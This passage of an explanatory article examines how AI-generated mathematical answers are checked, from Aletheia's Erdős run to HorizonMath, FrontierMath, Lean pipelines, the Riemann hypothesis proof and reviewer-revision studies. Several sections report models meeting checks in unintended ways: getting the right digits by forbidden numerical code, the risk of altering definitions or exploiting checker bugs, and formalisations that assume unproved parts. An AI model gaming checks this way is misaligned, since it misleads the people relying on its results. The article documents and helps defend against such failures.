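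| Apparently new | People | 4 | 31% |

The 13 answers to the intended question are 6.5% of the 200 graded. The graders could not reach a verdict on the other 12 approved answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

About two-thirds of the answers the verifier approved were wrong. Nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected, so the share of correct answers it approved is unknown, but the counts limit how good it can have been. If all the rejected answers were wrong, the verifier approved every correct answer and 137 of 625 wrong ones (22%), making it about 4.6 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. If it rejected some correct answers, the ratio was lower.

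"Technically correct" is also a fairly lenient grade. The answer to problem 652 cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team couldn't find, and it used the wrong exponents. The graders still accepted it because a real theorem from 1998 supports the same argument. A UQ reviewer rejected an answer for one invented reference, so the 31.5% here and the 11% for UQ aren't comparable.

Graders sometimes disagreed even under the same rules. Five mathematicians read the first answer to problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain fast-shrinking series is always irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step that relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems", and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. For this problem only, the paper uses an answer from a later run.

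### Correct answers to the wrong question

Human graders found mathematical errors in 137 of 200 answers (69%). A larger share of the 63 mathematically valid answers failed the next check, as 50 (79%) did not address what Erdős had meant to ask. Many of those 50 were trivial.

Feng and colleagues trace most of these failures to terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which conventions it uses, but the team hadn't given Aletheia those explanations. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to different ways of combining two sequences. The sixth term of an additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while the sixth term of a Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. A valid proof about one kind can be irrelevant to a question about the other.

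The companion paper adds that the model tends to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer. Screening then raises the share of misread problems among the answers that pass, because the model produces valid proofs for easy questions but mostly not for hard ones. If Aletheia misread 70 of the 700 problems as easy ones and solved 50 of those, and solved 2% of the 630 it read properly, it would have about 63 correct answers. Four-fifths of them would not address the intended question, which matches the actual result.

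#### A missing condition in problem 654

Sometimes the listing was wrong. Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others.

Aletheia's answer was no. It put half of the points on the vertical axis and half on the horizontal axis, in pairs on opposite sides of the centre. From any point on the vertical axis, both members of a horizontal pair are equally far away, so the *n*/2 horizontal points give only *n*/4 different distances. The other vertical points add fewer than *n*/2, so the total is below three-quarters of *n*. The same bound holds for points on the horizontal axis. Aletheia used powers of 3 for the vertical positions and powers of 2 for the horizontal ones, so no four points lie on a circle.

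This is a valid counterexample to the question as listed, but in earlier papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules the construction out. Aletheia's answer mentioned that condition and included a solution to the harder version, but that solution was wrong. Feng and colleagues counted the valid part as a partial solution, so it is one of the 13.

#### A missing condition in problem 75

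Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them. The task is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, the smallest uncountable infinity, if joined vertices must differ in colour. Any large finite piece of the graph must also contain a big set of vertices with no lines between them.

Aletheia solved the problem as listed by applying a theorem from 2020. Another internal model solved a stronger version, in which the unjoined set must be at least a fixed fraction of the piece. The vertices of its graph are pairs (*x*, *y*) from a huge ordered set, with *x* before *y*, and a line joins (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). If a coin flip assigns each element to group A or group B, the pairs that start in A and end in B form an unjoined set, because the element shared by two joined pairs would have to be in both groups. Each pair has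 a one-in-four chance of starting in A and ending in B, so some way of splitting the elements gives an unjoined set with at least a quarter of the pairs in the piece.

The team had to repair another step of this proof, but the more serious error was in the question. After consulting outside experts, they learned that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ vertices, and the second model's graph has more. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he had stated it correctly in 1982.

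The cycle consistency check in UQ would probably have passed both answers, because they fit the questions as worded. Searching for other statements of the same problem before attempting it would be a better safeguard, because in both cases an earlier paper by Erdős contained the missing condition. Supplying the website's definitions with each problem would take even less work.

### Which answers were new

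The remaining 13 answers fall into four groups:

| Kind of result | Problems |
|---|---|
| New and complete | 652, 1051 |
| New, but for only part of the question | 654, 1040 |
| Worked out by Aletheia, but already known | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Found by Aletheia in published work | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

That makes four apparently new solutions and nine that already existed. Feng and colleagues had counted five new ones in their January 2026 abstract. Wouter van Doorn, an active contributor to Bloom's website, then noticed that the question Aletheia had solved in problem 935 was almost identical to one in problem 367. He had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025, about two weeks before the run. Feng and colleagues moved Aletheia's solution to the "already known" group on 5 February.

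Later accounts, including Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), therefore give the total as four. The companion paper does too, but one of its sentences still lists five problem numbers, including 935.

The count had once been as high as nine. Every reduction came from finding earlier work rather than a mathematical error. The count could fall again, since the team thinks people may have discovered the remaining four solutions years ago but not considered them worth publishing.

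Earlier solutions can be very hard to find. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, but its authors apparently didn't realise that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 concerns whether products of central binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*) can match in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found an infinite family of matches, including one with *m* = 3, 4 and 50 on one side and 2, 6 and 49 on the other. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether the result is new, and the problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

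On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student who later joined the project, announced a solution to Problem 333 by GPT-5.2 as possibly the first of its kind. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had published the answer in a 1977 paper. The correction came from the Aletheia team, whose agent had already found that paper.

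The same problem occurs outside Erdős's questions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a project on open problems in another field of mathematics, recorded 140 cases that the literature had already answered and 116 more where published results implied the answer. The paper still presents its remaining claims of novelty as provisional.

#### Checking for unacknowledged borrowing

An answer that matches earlier work may be an independent discovery, or the model may have learned the argument in training and repeated it without credit. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism".

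The team checked for borrowing by searching the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the earlier source. For problem 935, borrowing from van Doorn's comment is unlikely, because the logs contain no visit to the page with the comment and he posted it after the base model's training data ended. For problem 1089, the 1981 paper never appears in the logs, but its sequel, which has almost the same title and authors, appears repeatedly. The team considers this a very likely case of borrowing.

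Log searches can show that an agent opened a source but can't rule out that it learned the argument during training. A proof checker wouldn't help either, because it can't determine whether a result is new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*.

### How much expert work it took

Feng and colleagues don't report how many hours the checking took. Of the paper's 24 authors, 18 contributed to the mathematics. Most graders weren't specialists in the relevant fields, so they first cut the 212 answers quickly to a shortlist of 27, accepting that some judgments would be less reliable. They had largely finished by 21 December, 12 days after the run ended. A smaller group of specialists then examined the shortlist and consulted outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a result was new.

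The last step took the longest, even though it involved the fewest answers. Specialists had to check whether each solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. This limits how much labour a better correctness check could save. Even if the verifier had rejected all 137 flawed answers, people would still have had to make these checks on the other 63.

The team graded 53 answers for each apparently new solution. In the team's view, none of the four solutions would be enough for a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises. However, mathematicians and AI models extended the answer to problem 1051, which led to a paper. Feng and colleagues note that claims about AI speeding up science tend to leave out the time people spend checking failed answers.

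### Aletheia compared with its base model

In the companion paper, the team also tried Gemini Deep Think on the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. It solved only 8, though it used the same base model as Aletheia and about twice as much compute per problem.

Deep Think solved seven of the eight problems for which Aletheia had worked out an answer itself, including three of the four new ones, but only one of the five that Aletheia had answered from published work. Aletheia's advantage on these problems may therefore come more from searching the literature than from its verifier.

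The comparison also favours Aletheia, because the team tested Deep Think only on problems that Aletheia had already solved. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed, and Aletheia might not solve all 13 again.

On a set of 30 olympiad-style proof problems, Aletheia scored 95.1%, compared with 65.7% for the July 2025 version of Deep Think. Part of that gain comes from a stronger base model, but Aletheia also beat Deep Think when both used the newer one. Its answers were much less reliable on harder questions:

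| Questions | Share answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 97% | 98% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| Open Erdős problems | 30% | 31.5% |

Aletheia returned no answer more often as the questions got harder, but not often enough to keep its precision high. The Erdős run used an older, weaker base model than the other two tests. That and the lower base rate probably each explain some of the drop in precision.

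These figures don't measure how often the same verifier would pass a stronger model's wrong answers. To measure that, the team would have to run several answer models on the 700 problems and grade the answers that passed.

### AI results on Erdős problems since then

Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding forgotten solutions in the literature.

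In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a second Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, a far more important result than any of Aletheia's. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems. By then, Bloom's database had 652 open problems and 565 solved ones, up from 483 solved in January.

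Most of these announcements don't include the number of failed attempts, so they can't be compared with Aletheia's 4 out of 700. Adamczewski and Bloom addressed this in September with *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. The test allowed $300 per problem and required formal proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

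## Programs and proof checkers as the final automated check

Aletheia's last automated check was a language model reading prose, and about two-thirds of the answers it approved were wrong. If an answer is in a form that a computer can test, a program can make the last check instead, and a confident writing style won't affect the result.

If the program never accepts a wrong answer, the false-accept rate *f* is zero. Precision is then 100% at any base rate, and the pass rate is *pt*, the share of all candidate answers that are both correct and accepted. But a program tests only the conditions someone wrote into it, and those conditions can be wrong.

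### Programs that test an object

Some open problems could be solved by finding an object that is hard to construct but easy to check. For example, nobody knows whether there are three 10-by-10 grids of digits in which every row and column contains each digit once, and overlaying any two grids gives each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once. A program can check three proposed grids almost instantly.

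This is one of the 113 problems in HorizonMath, which Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) released in March and later expanded. As they explain in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, it accepts three kinds of answer:

- an object with all the required properties, like the grids
- a construction that beats the best published one
- an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute as a decimal

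Most of the problems ask for a formula. To pass, the formula's value must match a reference decimal value to 20 digits, or to as many digits as people have verified. For instance, GPT-5.4 Pro found a short formula for an integral from a physics calculation, and it matches the integral's computed value to 140 digits. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though it doesn't prove the formula is correct.

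The bigger weakness is that a model can get the right digits without finding a formula, by writing code that evaluates the integral numerically. This adds nothing to what people already knew. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to check each answer for forbidden methods, so the result still depends partly on how that model classifies the answer.

| Answer model | Solved, of 10 with known solutions | Solved, of 103 unsolved | Right number, forbidden method |
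|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Without the inspection, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have passed on 60 problems instead of 10, and GPT-5.4 Pro on 51 instead of 8. The inspection rejected only four to six otherwise passing answers from each of the three weakest models. Persuasive wording can't get a bad argument past a program, but a stronger model may be better at meeting the program's conditions in unintended ways.

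Model strength is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues link the GPT models' high counts to their tendency to attempt more problems. The setup also seems to matter, since Sol used forbidden methods 50 times in Codex and 16 times outside it.

#### Why two problems were removed

FrontierMath: Open Problems, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a separate checking program for each of its 50 problems. One problem on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page is to find networks of points in which neither the lines present nor the missing lines form certain patterns. People have to write each program by hand, and a program can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

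On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI (2026) removed two problems because the programs that checked answers to them weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. One problem was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that passing one strand through another once can undo it. A program can test such an algorithm on only a limited number of knots, and a correct algorithm may be too slow to finish.

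The problem was a low true-accept rate. False accepts are also possible, because some of the programs check for strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts in the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* points out that most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Even a problem that does fit may have no solution of the required kind. A program can confirm that three grids work, but if no such grids exist, no submission can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason.

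### From a formal statement to an accepted proof

A proof checker such as Lean can handle general statements. Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof, and its shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems that are already formalised.

*FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean to test models on 68 conjectures. A proof has to get through the following steps:

1. Someone writes the conjecture in Lean. For 50 of the 68, the team used existing statements from Formal Conjectures, a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.
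2. The model tries to prove either the conjecture or its negation. It has 72 hours, $300 and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access.
3. A program called Comparator compiles the submission in an isolated environment. It checks that the theorem is identical to the original statement and that every definition behind it is unchanged.
4. Comparator checks which axioms the proof uses and allows only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.
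5. The kernel checks the whole proof again from the beginning, because code in the submission could have bypassed it during compilation.

Compiling is therefore only a small part of the check. Without the third step, for instance, a model could make the conjecture trivially true by changing a definition, and the kernel would accept the proof.

### Stronger models when wrong proofs can't pass

The table gives results for the 68 open conjectures and for a separate set of 100 statements, most of them known results. The second set comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), by Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues.

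| Test | Answer model | Proved or disproved |
|---|---|---|
| 68 open conjectures, one attempt | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 3% |
| | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% each |
| 100 statements, single reply | Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% |
| The same 100, testing drafts in Lean | Claude Opus 5 | 68% |
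| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% |

Solving two of 68 problems when the other models solved none is, by itself, weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better. But the team also made further attempts with that model. Counting the benchmark run, it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once and failed. If all five had the same chance of success, this split between successes and failures would have a probability of about 1 in 210 for problem 74 and 1 in 70 for problem 126.

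Claude Opus 5's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 on single replies is also clear because it is averaged over ten runs. The nine-point gap between them when Lean is available comes from one run each and could be chance.

Stronger models still pass more often when a proof checker runs the final check, and none of that lead comes from mistakes in a proof that looks convincing. This is the clearest evidence so far that stronger models pass more often partly because their answers are better. It doesn't show how much of their lead comes from better answers in pipelines where a model makes the final judgment.

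The pass rate measures skill with Lean as well as mathematical ability, because a model has to find a correct argument and write it in Lean. Letting GPT-5.6 Luna test its drafts raised its score by more than 35 points, over twice the gap between the best and worst models on single replies. Some of the difference between models may likewise come from skill with Lean.

A single attempt also understates what a model can do. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, for over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of them as solved since August, counting solutions by anyone. The first problem solved in FrontierMath: Open Problems is a similar case. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it first, but Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other model versions could also solve it at least some of the time.

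### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The Google DeepMind search mentioned earlier, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, also used formal proofs. Its 353 "problems" were formal statements from Formal Conjectures, which can include several statements for one Erdős problem, covering its parts or easier variants. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine statements the agent resolved belong to seven problems, only four of which it unambiguously settled.

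Two of the other three problems are still open, because the agent settled only some parts or a variant. The answer to the third depends on the meaning of "density", which measures what share of the whole numbers a set contains. The agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the one with upper density, but the version with lower density remains open. All of these proofs are valid, but people still had to work out which problems they solved.

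Other formal statements are simply mistaken. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement claims that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Nobody could prove the statement, but if a test also accepts disproofs, a model could pass with this one-line counterexample.

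Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 faulty statements. In 48% of the cases, the person or AI writing the statement had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. In another 35%, the writer had overlooked how Lean defines something, as in the Fermat example. Only about 5% of the statements were faulty because the source itself contained an error.

A check of the 100-statement set used above found 14 that didn't match their sources:

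- Seven had small changes in meaning but were still valid problems and at least as hard.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, so a model could get credit for proving too little.

An error rate of three in 100 hardly affects scores on known results, but it matters more on open problems, where correct solutions are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 open conjectures contain a mistake that makes them trivial. A model that solves all 20 of those, and 3% of the other 980, will produce about 49 accepted proofs, of which about two in five will settle a different question from the one intended.

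Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system that searches for Lean proofs, regularly attempts statements in the collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect AlphaProof's results, they mainly find faulty statements. The maintainers therefore inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the 18 statements AI wrote for the Erdős test passed an initial review, but that the team was still seeking expert help.

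#### When the statement comes with the proof

Comparator needs a trusted statement to compare the submission with, and there may not be one if the same model writes both the statement and the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November, Buzzard had reported that in about 38 of 290 cases with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, contains an announced proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

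Kalfus and Lidický (2026) ran into a related problem in *An automated proof that R(B_8, B_10) = 37*. Their proof first shows that any counterexample would have to be a very regular kind of graph, then shows that no such graph exists. When they asked AI systems to translate the proof into Lean, the systems often proved only the second part and assumed the first. The resulting code would compile without proving the theorem.

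### Correct ideas that don't pass

A proof checker can also reject a lot of good mathematics. The natural-language proof that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep result that wasn't in Lean's library, so it had to be derived rather than cited as in the paper.

A model could find the right argument but reach the $300 limit before it finishes writing it up. Kalfus's software found the argument for the graph theorem in about 30 minutes but failed to formalise it. GPT-5.5 Pro later produced a complete Lean proof from the written paper. Nobody knows how many of GPT-6 Astra's 66 failed attempts on the Erdős problems contained a good argument.

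For other problems, even the statement is hard to formalize. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard describes an attempt to state it that required over 10,000 lines of extra code, and checking a statement of that length is a serious job in itself. Many of the UQ questions, such as those about history or half-remembered stories, have no formal version.

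Formal proof is a poor replacement for a general validator. For the answers it can handle, a pass is very reliable, but a failure is only weak evidence that the underlying idea was wrong.

### Checks after the Riemann hypothesis proof compiled

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled without errors that afternoon.

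*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier. The statement is that wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, with exceptions for the negative even numbers, where the function is known to be zero, and for the input 1. The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires a value for every input.

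The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Together with Sutherland's records, it shows how much checking people did beyond compiling the code:

| Check | What could otherwise go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the formal statement | The statement differs from the Riemann hypothesis | Correct |
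| Two tools compare the proved theorem with a separate copy | The code proves something else or changes a definition | Identical |
| A program lists the axioms | The proof assumes something unproved | Only the three standard ones |
| Sutherland compares the library files with the official versions | Someone has altered Mathlib | Identical |
| Lean's kernel rechecks every file | Code bypassed the kernel during compilation | Accepted |
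| Independently written checkers test an exported copy | Lean's kernel has a bug | Accepted |
| Checkers with their own correctness proofs test the copy | Lean's logic has a flaw | Accepted |

The last two checks guard against bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hadn't seen a model do so without being asked, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false result. It checked the entire Riemann proof in about three minutes.

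Some checkers returned no verdict at first. Two older versions stopped because they didn't support one construction in the proof. A third reached its default step limit on five files, which passed after Sutherland raised the limit. A pipeline that treated anything other than acceptance as a rejection could have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, a tool from the company behind the proof. The checking programs determined the result; the tool's origin would be a concern if a model had done so. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported file. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks that also finished without errors.

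None of this required anyone to understand the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

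## Returning rejected answers for revision

The UQ validator discards an answer once a stage rejects it, whereas Aletheia sends it on for revision. A pipeline can respond to a rejection in three ways:

- discard the answer, with or without asking for a fresh one
- return it to the answer model with the reviewer's criticism
- replace it with an answer that the reviewer writes

This choice determines what a false rejection costs. If the pipeline discards a correct answer, a fresh attempt will recover it only as often as the model gets that question right, which on a very hard question may be one time in twenty. If the pipeline returns the answer, the answer model can still stand by it. Revision can also turn wrong answers into correct ones, so the balance matters. Bui and Mai (2026) express it as a sum in *Who Should Verify?*:

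final correct answers = originally correct answers + repaired answers − spoiled answers

A spoiled answer is one that was correct before the review and wrong after it.

### One answer model, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026) measured each part of this sum in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Three reviewers then each judged all 100 solutions without seeing the answer key. They were Gemini itself, OpenAI's mid-sized open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and revised the solution once.

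| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 52% | 668 |
| Gemini itself | 41 (85%) | 18 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 (56%) | 1 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% | 1,353 |

Gemini found the most errors when reviewing its own answers, but gpt-oss-20b's reviews helped more. After gpt-oss-20b's reviews, 12 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, which is very unlikely to be chance. The six-point gain from self-review could be chance, and so could the gap between 58% and 64%. The difference in false rejections is much less likely to be chance. Gemini rejected 17 of its own correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no correct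 answers that Gemini accepted.

Llama doubled the token use without changing any final answers. It described one solution as having "correctly calculated" an area and reached a final answer of 6, when the right answer was 133. With an earlier, longer prompt, it mostly returned empty text instead.

If the pipeline had discarded rejected answers, Gemini might have looked like the better checker. It accepted 34 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, a precision of 83%, while gpt-oss-20b accepted 51 correct and 21 wrong, or 71%. Strictness helps when rejected answers are discarded, but it puts more correct answers at risk when they are returned for revision. The comparison is shaky, however, because a rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. The model may never have finished judging most of the 21 wrong answers counted as accepted.

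The experiment also uses only one answer model, one prompt and one round of revision. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have wrongly rejected some solutions because of steps they couldn't see. Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b could solve alone, so its advantage might come from being stronger at mathematics, from belonging to another model family, or both.

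### Why self-review did little damage

In self-review, Gemini rejected 18 correct answers but made only 3 of them wrong on revision, because it returned the other 15 unchanged. If it had followed the criticism every time and got all 18 wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the 52% without review.

In one of the three cases, Gemini correctly counted 17 circles in a triangle problem. The review claimed some circles must coincide, citing a well-known result in triangle geometry, and Gemini changed its answer to 7.

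Tanveer calls the reluctance to change "revision inertia" and warns that it can make a bad reviewer look safe. But Gemini's revision seems more selective than that, since it kept 15 of its 18 rejected correct answers (83%) and only 9 of its 41 rejected wrong ones (22%). Inertia alone would have preserved both kinds equally often. Perhaps a model that reworks a problem it can solve tends to reach the same answer again, so the revision acts as a second check on the reviewer. That would protect correct answers less on very hard questions, where the model might not find the same answer twice.

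*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same trade-off on 4,181 olympiad problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. It compares a pipeline with a separate reviewer to a group discussion in which three copies of the model had to approve a shared answer.

| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticism that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
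| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| First submitted answers that were correct | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The separate reviewer raised fewer false alarms, but the solver ignored most of its valid criticism. Telling the solver to acknowledge the criticism made this worse, and only 17.5% of valid criticism then changed the answer. The two designs differ in several ways, so the accuracy gap may not come only from how often the solver acted on valid criticism.

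Changing an answer also does not guarantee that it improves. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong across 14 combinations of model, test and method. Tanveer's figures are similar, with 26 of 35 changed answers wrong after self-review and 12 of 24 wrong after gpt-oss-20b's reviews.

### Revising compared with starting again

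A revision gives the model another attempt, and another attempt helps even without feedback. The fair comparison is therefore with a fresh attempt. Li and Li (2026) made it in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, using Lean as the checker so that a reviewer's misjudgments couldn't affect the result. Two models got four more tries at theorems they had failed to prove:

| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
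|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the failed attempt | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |

The harm came from the failed proof, which DeepSeek-Prover copied in 61% of attempts and Qwen in 17%. When the researchers showed a failed proof of a different theorem instead, copying almost disappeared, and DeepSeek-Prover solved 33 problems and Qwen 42. The error message offset the harm for Qwen, mainly by flagging outdated Lean syntax, but it didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. For Qwen, the gap between 45 and 40 is small enough to be due to chance.

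In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found a similar pattern with small coding models. With up to eight retries on 378 tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% by starting afresh and 68.8% by revising its failed program after seeing the test results. Its first attempts had solved 56.6%, so without the fresh-attempt baseline, revision would have appeared to add 12 points.

The disadvantage of revising shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters the two methods performed about equally. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that revision used tokens more efficiently than fresh attempts and that this advantage grew with model strength, but it tested only four models on HumanEval. Returning answers may therefore make more sense with a strong answer model. The pipeline in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) combines both methods by revising its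 two best candidates and asking for a third solution from scratch.

### When the reviewer writes the final answer

A stronger reviewer can raise accuracy by substituting its own answer, without checking the original. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) separate this effect from real checking in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models in each pair reviewed each other's answers, giving 96 combinations. The reviewer read the question and the full answer, then kept the answer or wrote a corrected one. Programs graded the results on 2,500 mathematics, 2,500 knowledge, 832 coding and 901 reasoning questions.

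Most studies measure how much review improves the answer model's results. Zhang and Shrestha also compare the reviewed results with those of the stronger model in the pair answering alone, and count only a gain over that model as verification. They call the rest "capability transfer". In mathematics, for example, review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B alone would have scored 6.4 points higher than the pair.

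Only 9 of the 96 combinations beat the stronger model alone. In eight of those, the weaker model was the reviewer, and its accuracy was usually close to the stronger model's. The successful weaker reviewers differed from the others in spoiling fewer correct answers.

When the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's answers, accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points over the weaker model alone. Questions that only the stronger model could solve alone contributed 8.4 points. The reviewer lost 1.8 points by spoiling answers that only the weaker model had got right, and gained 0.9 on questions that both or neither could solve alone. (These parts sum to 7.5 because of rounding.) This method looks only at which answers were correct, so when a reviewer finds a real error in a problem it could also have solved alone, the gain isn't counted as a benefit of checking.

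#### How a draft misleads the reviewer

Reviewers often gave up correct answers after reading a wrong one. On questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the other model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one.

One problem asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. As the reviewer, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied the list that ended at 29 and also answered 10.

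Reviewing itself wasn't the problem, since models shown their own answers instead kept over 90% of the correct answers in question. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before using the draft didn't help, probably because the draft was already in the prompt.

#### A fairer use of two models

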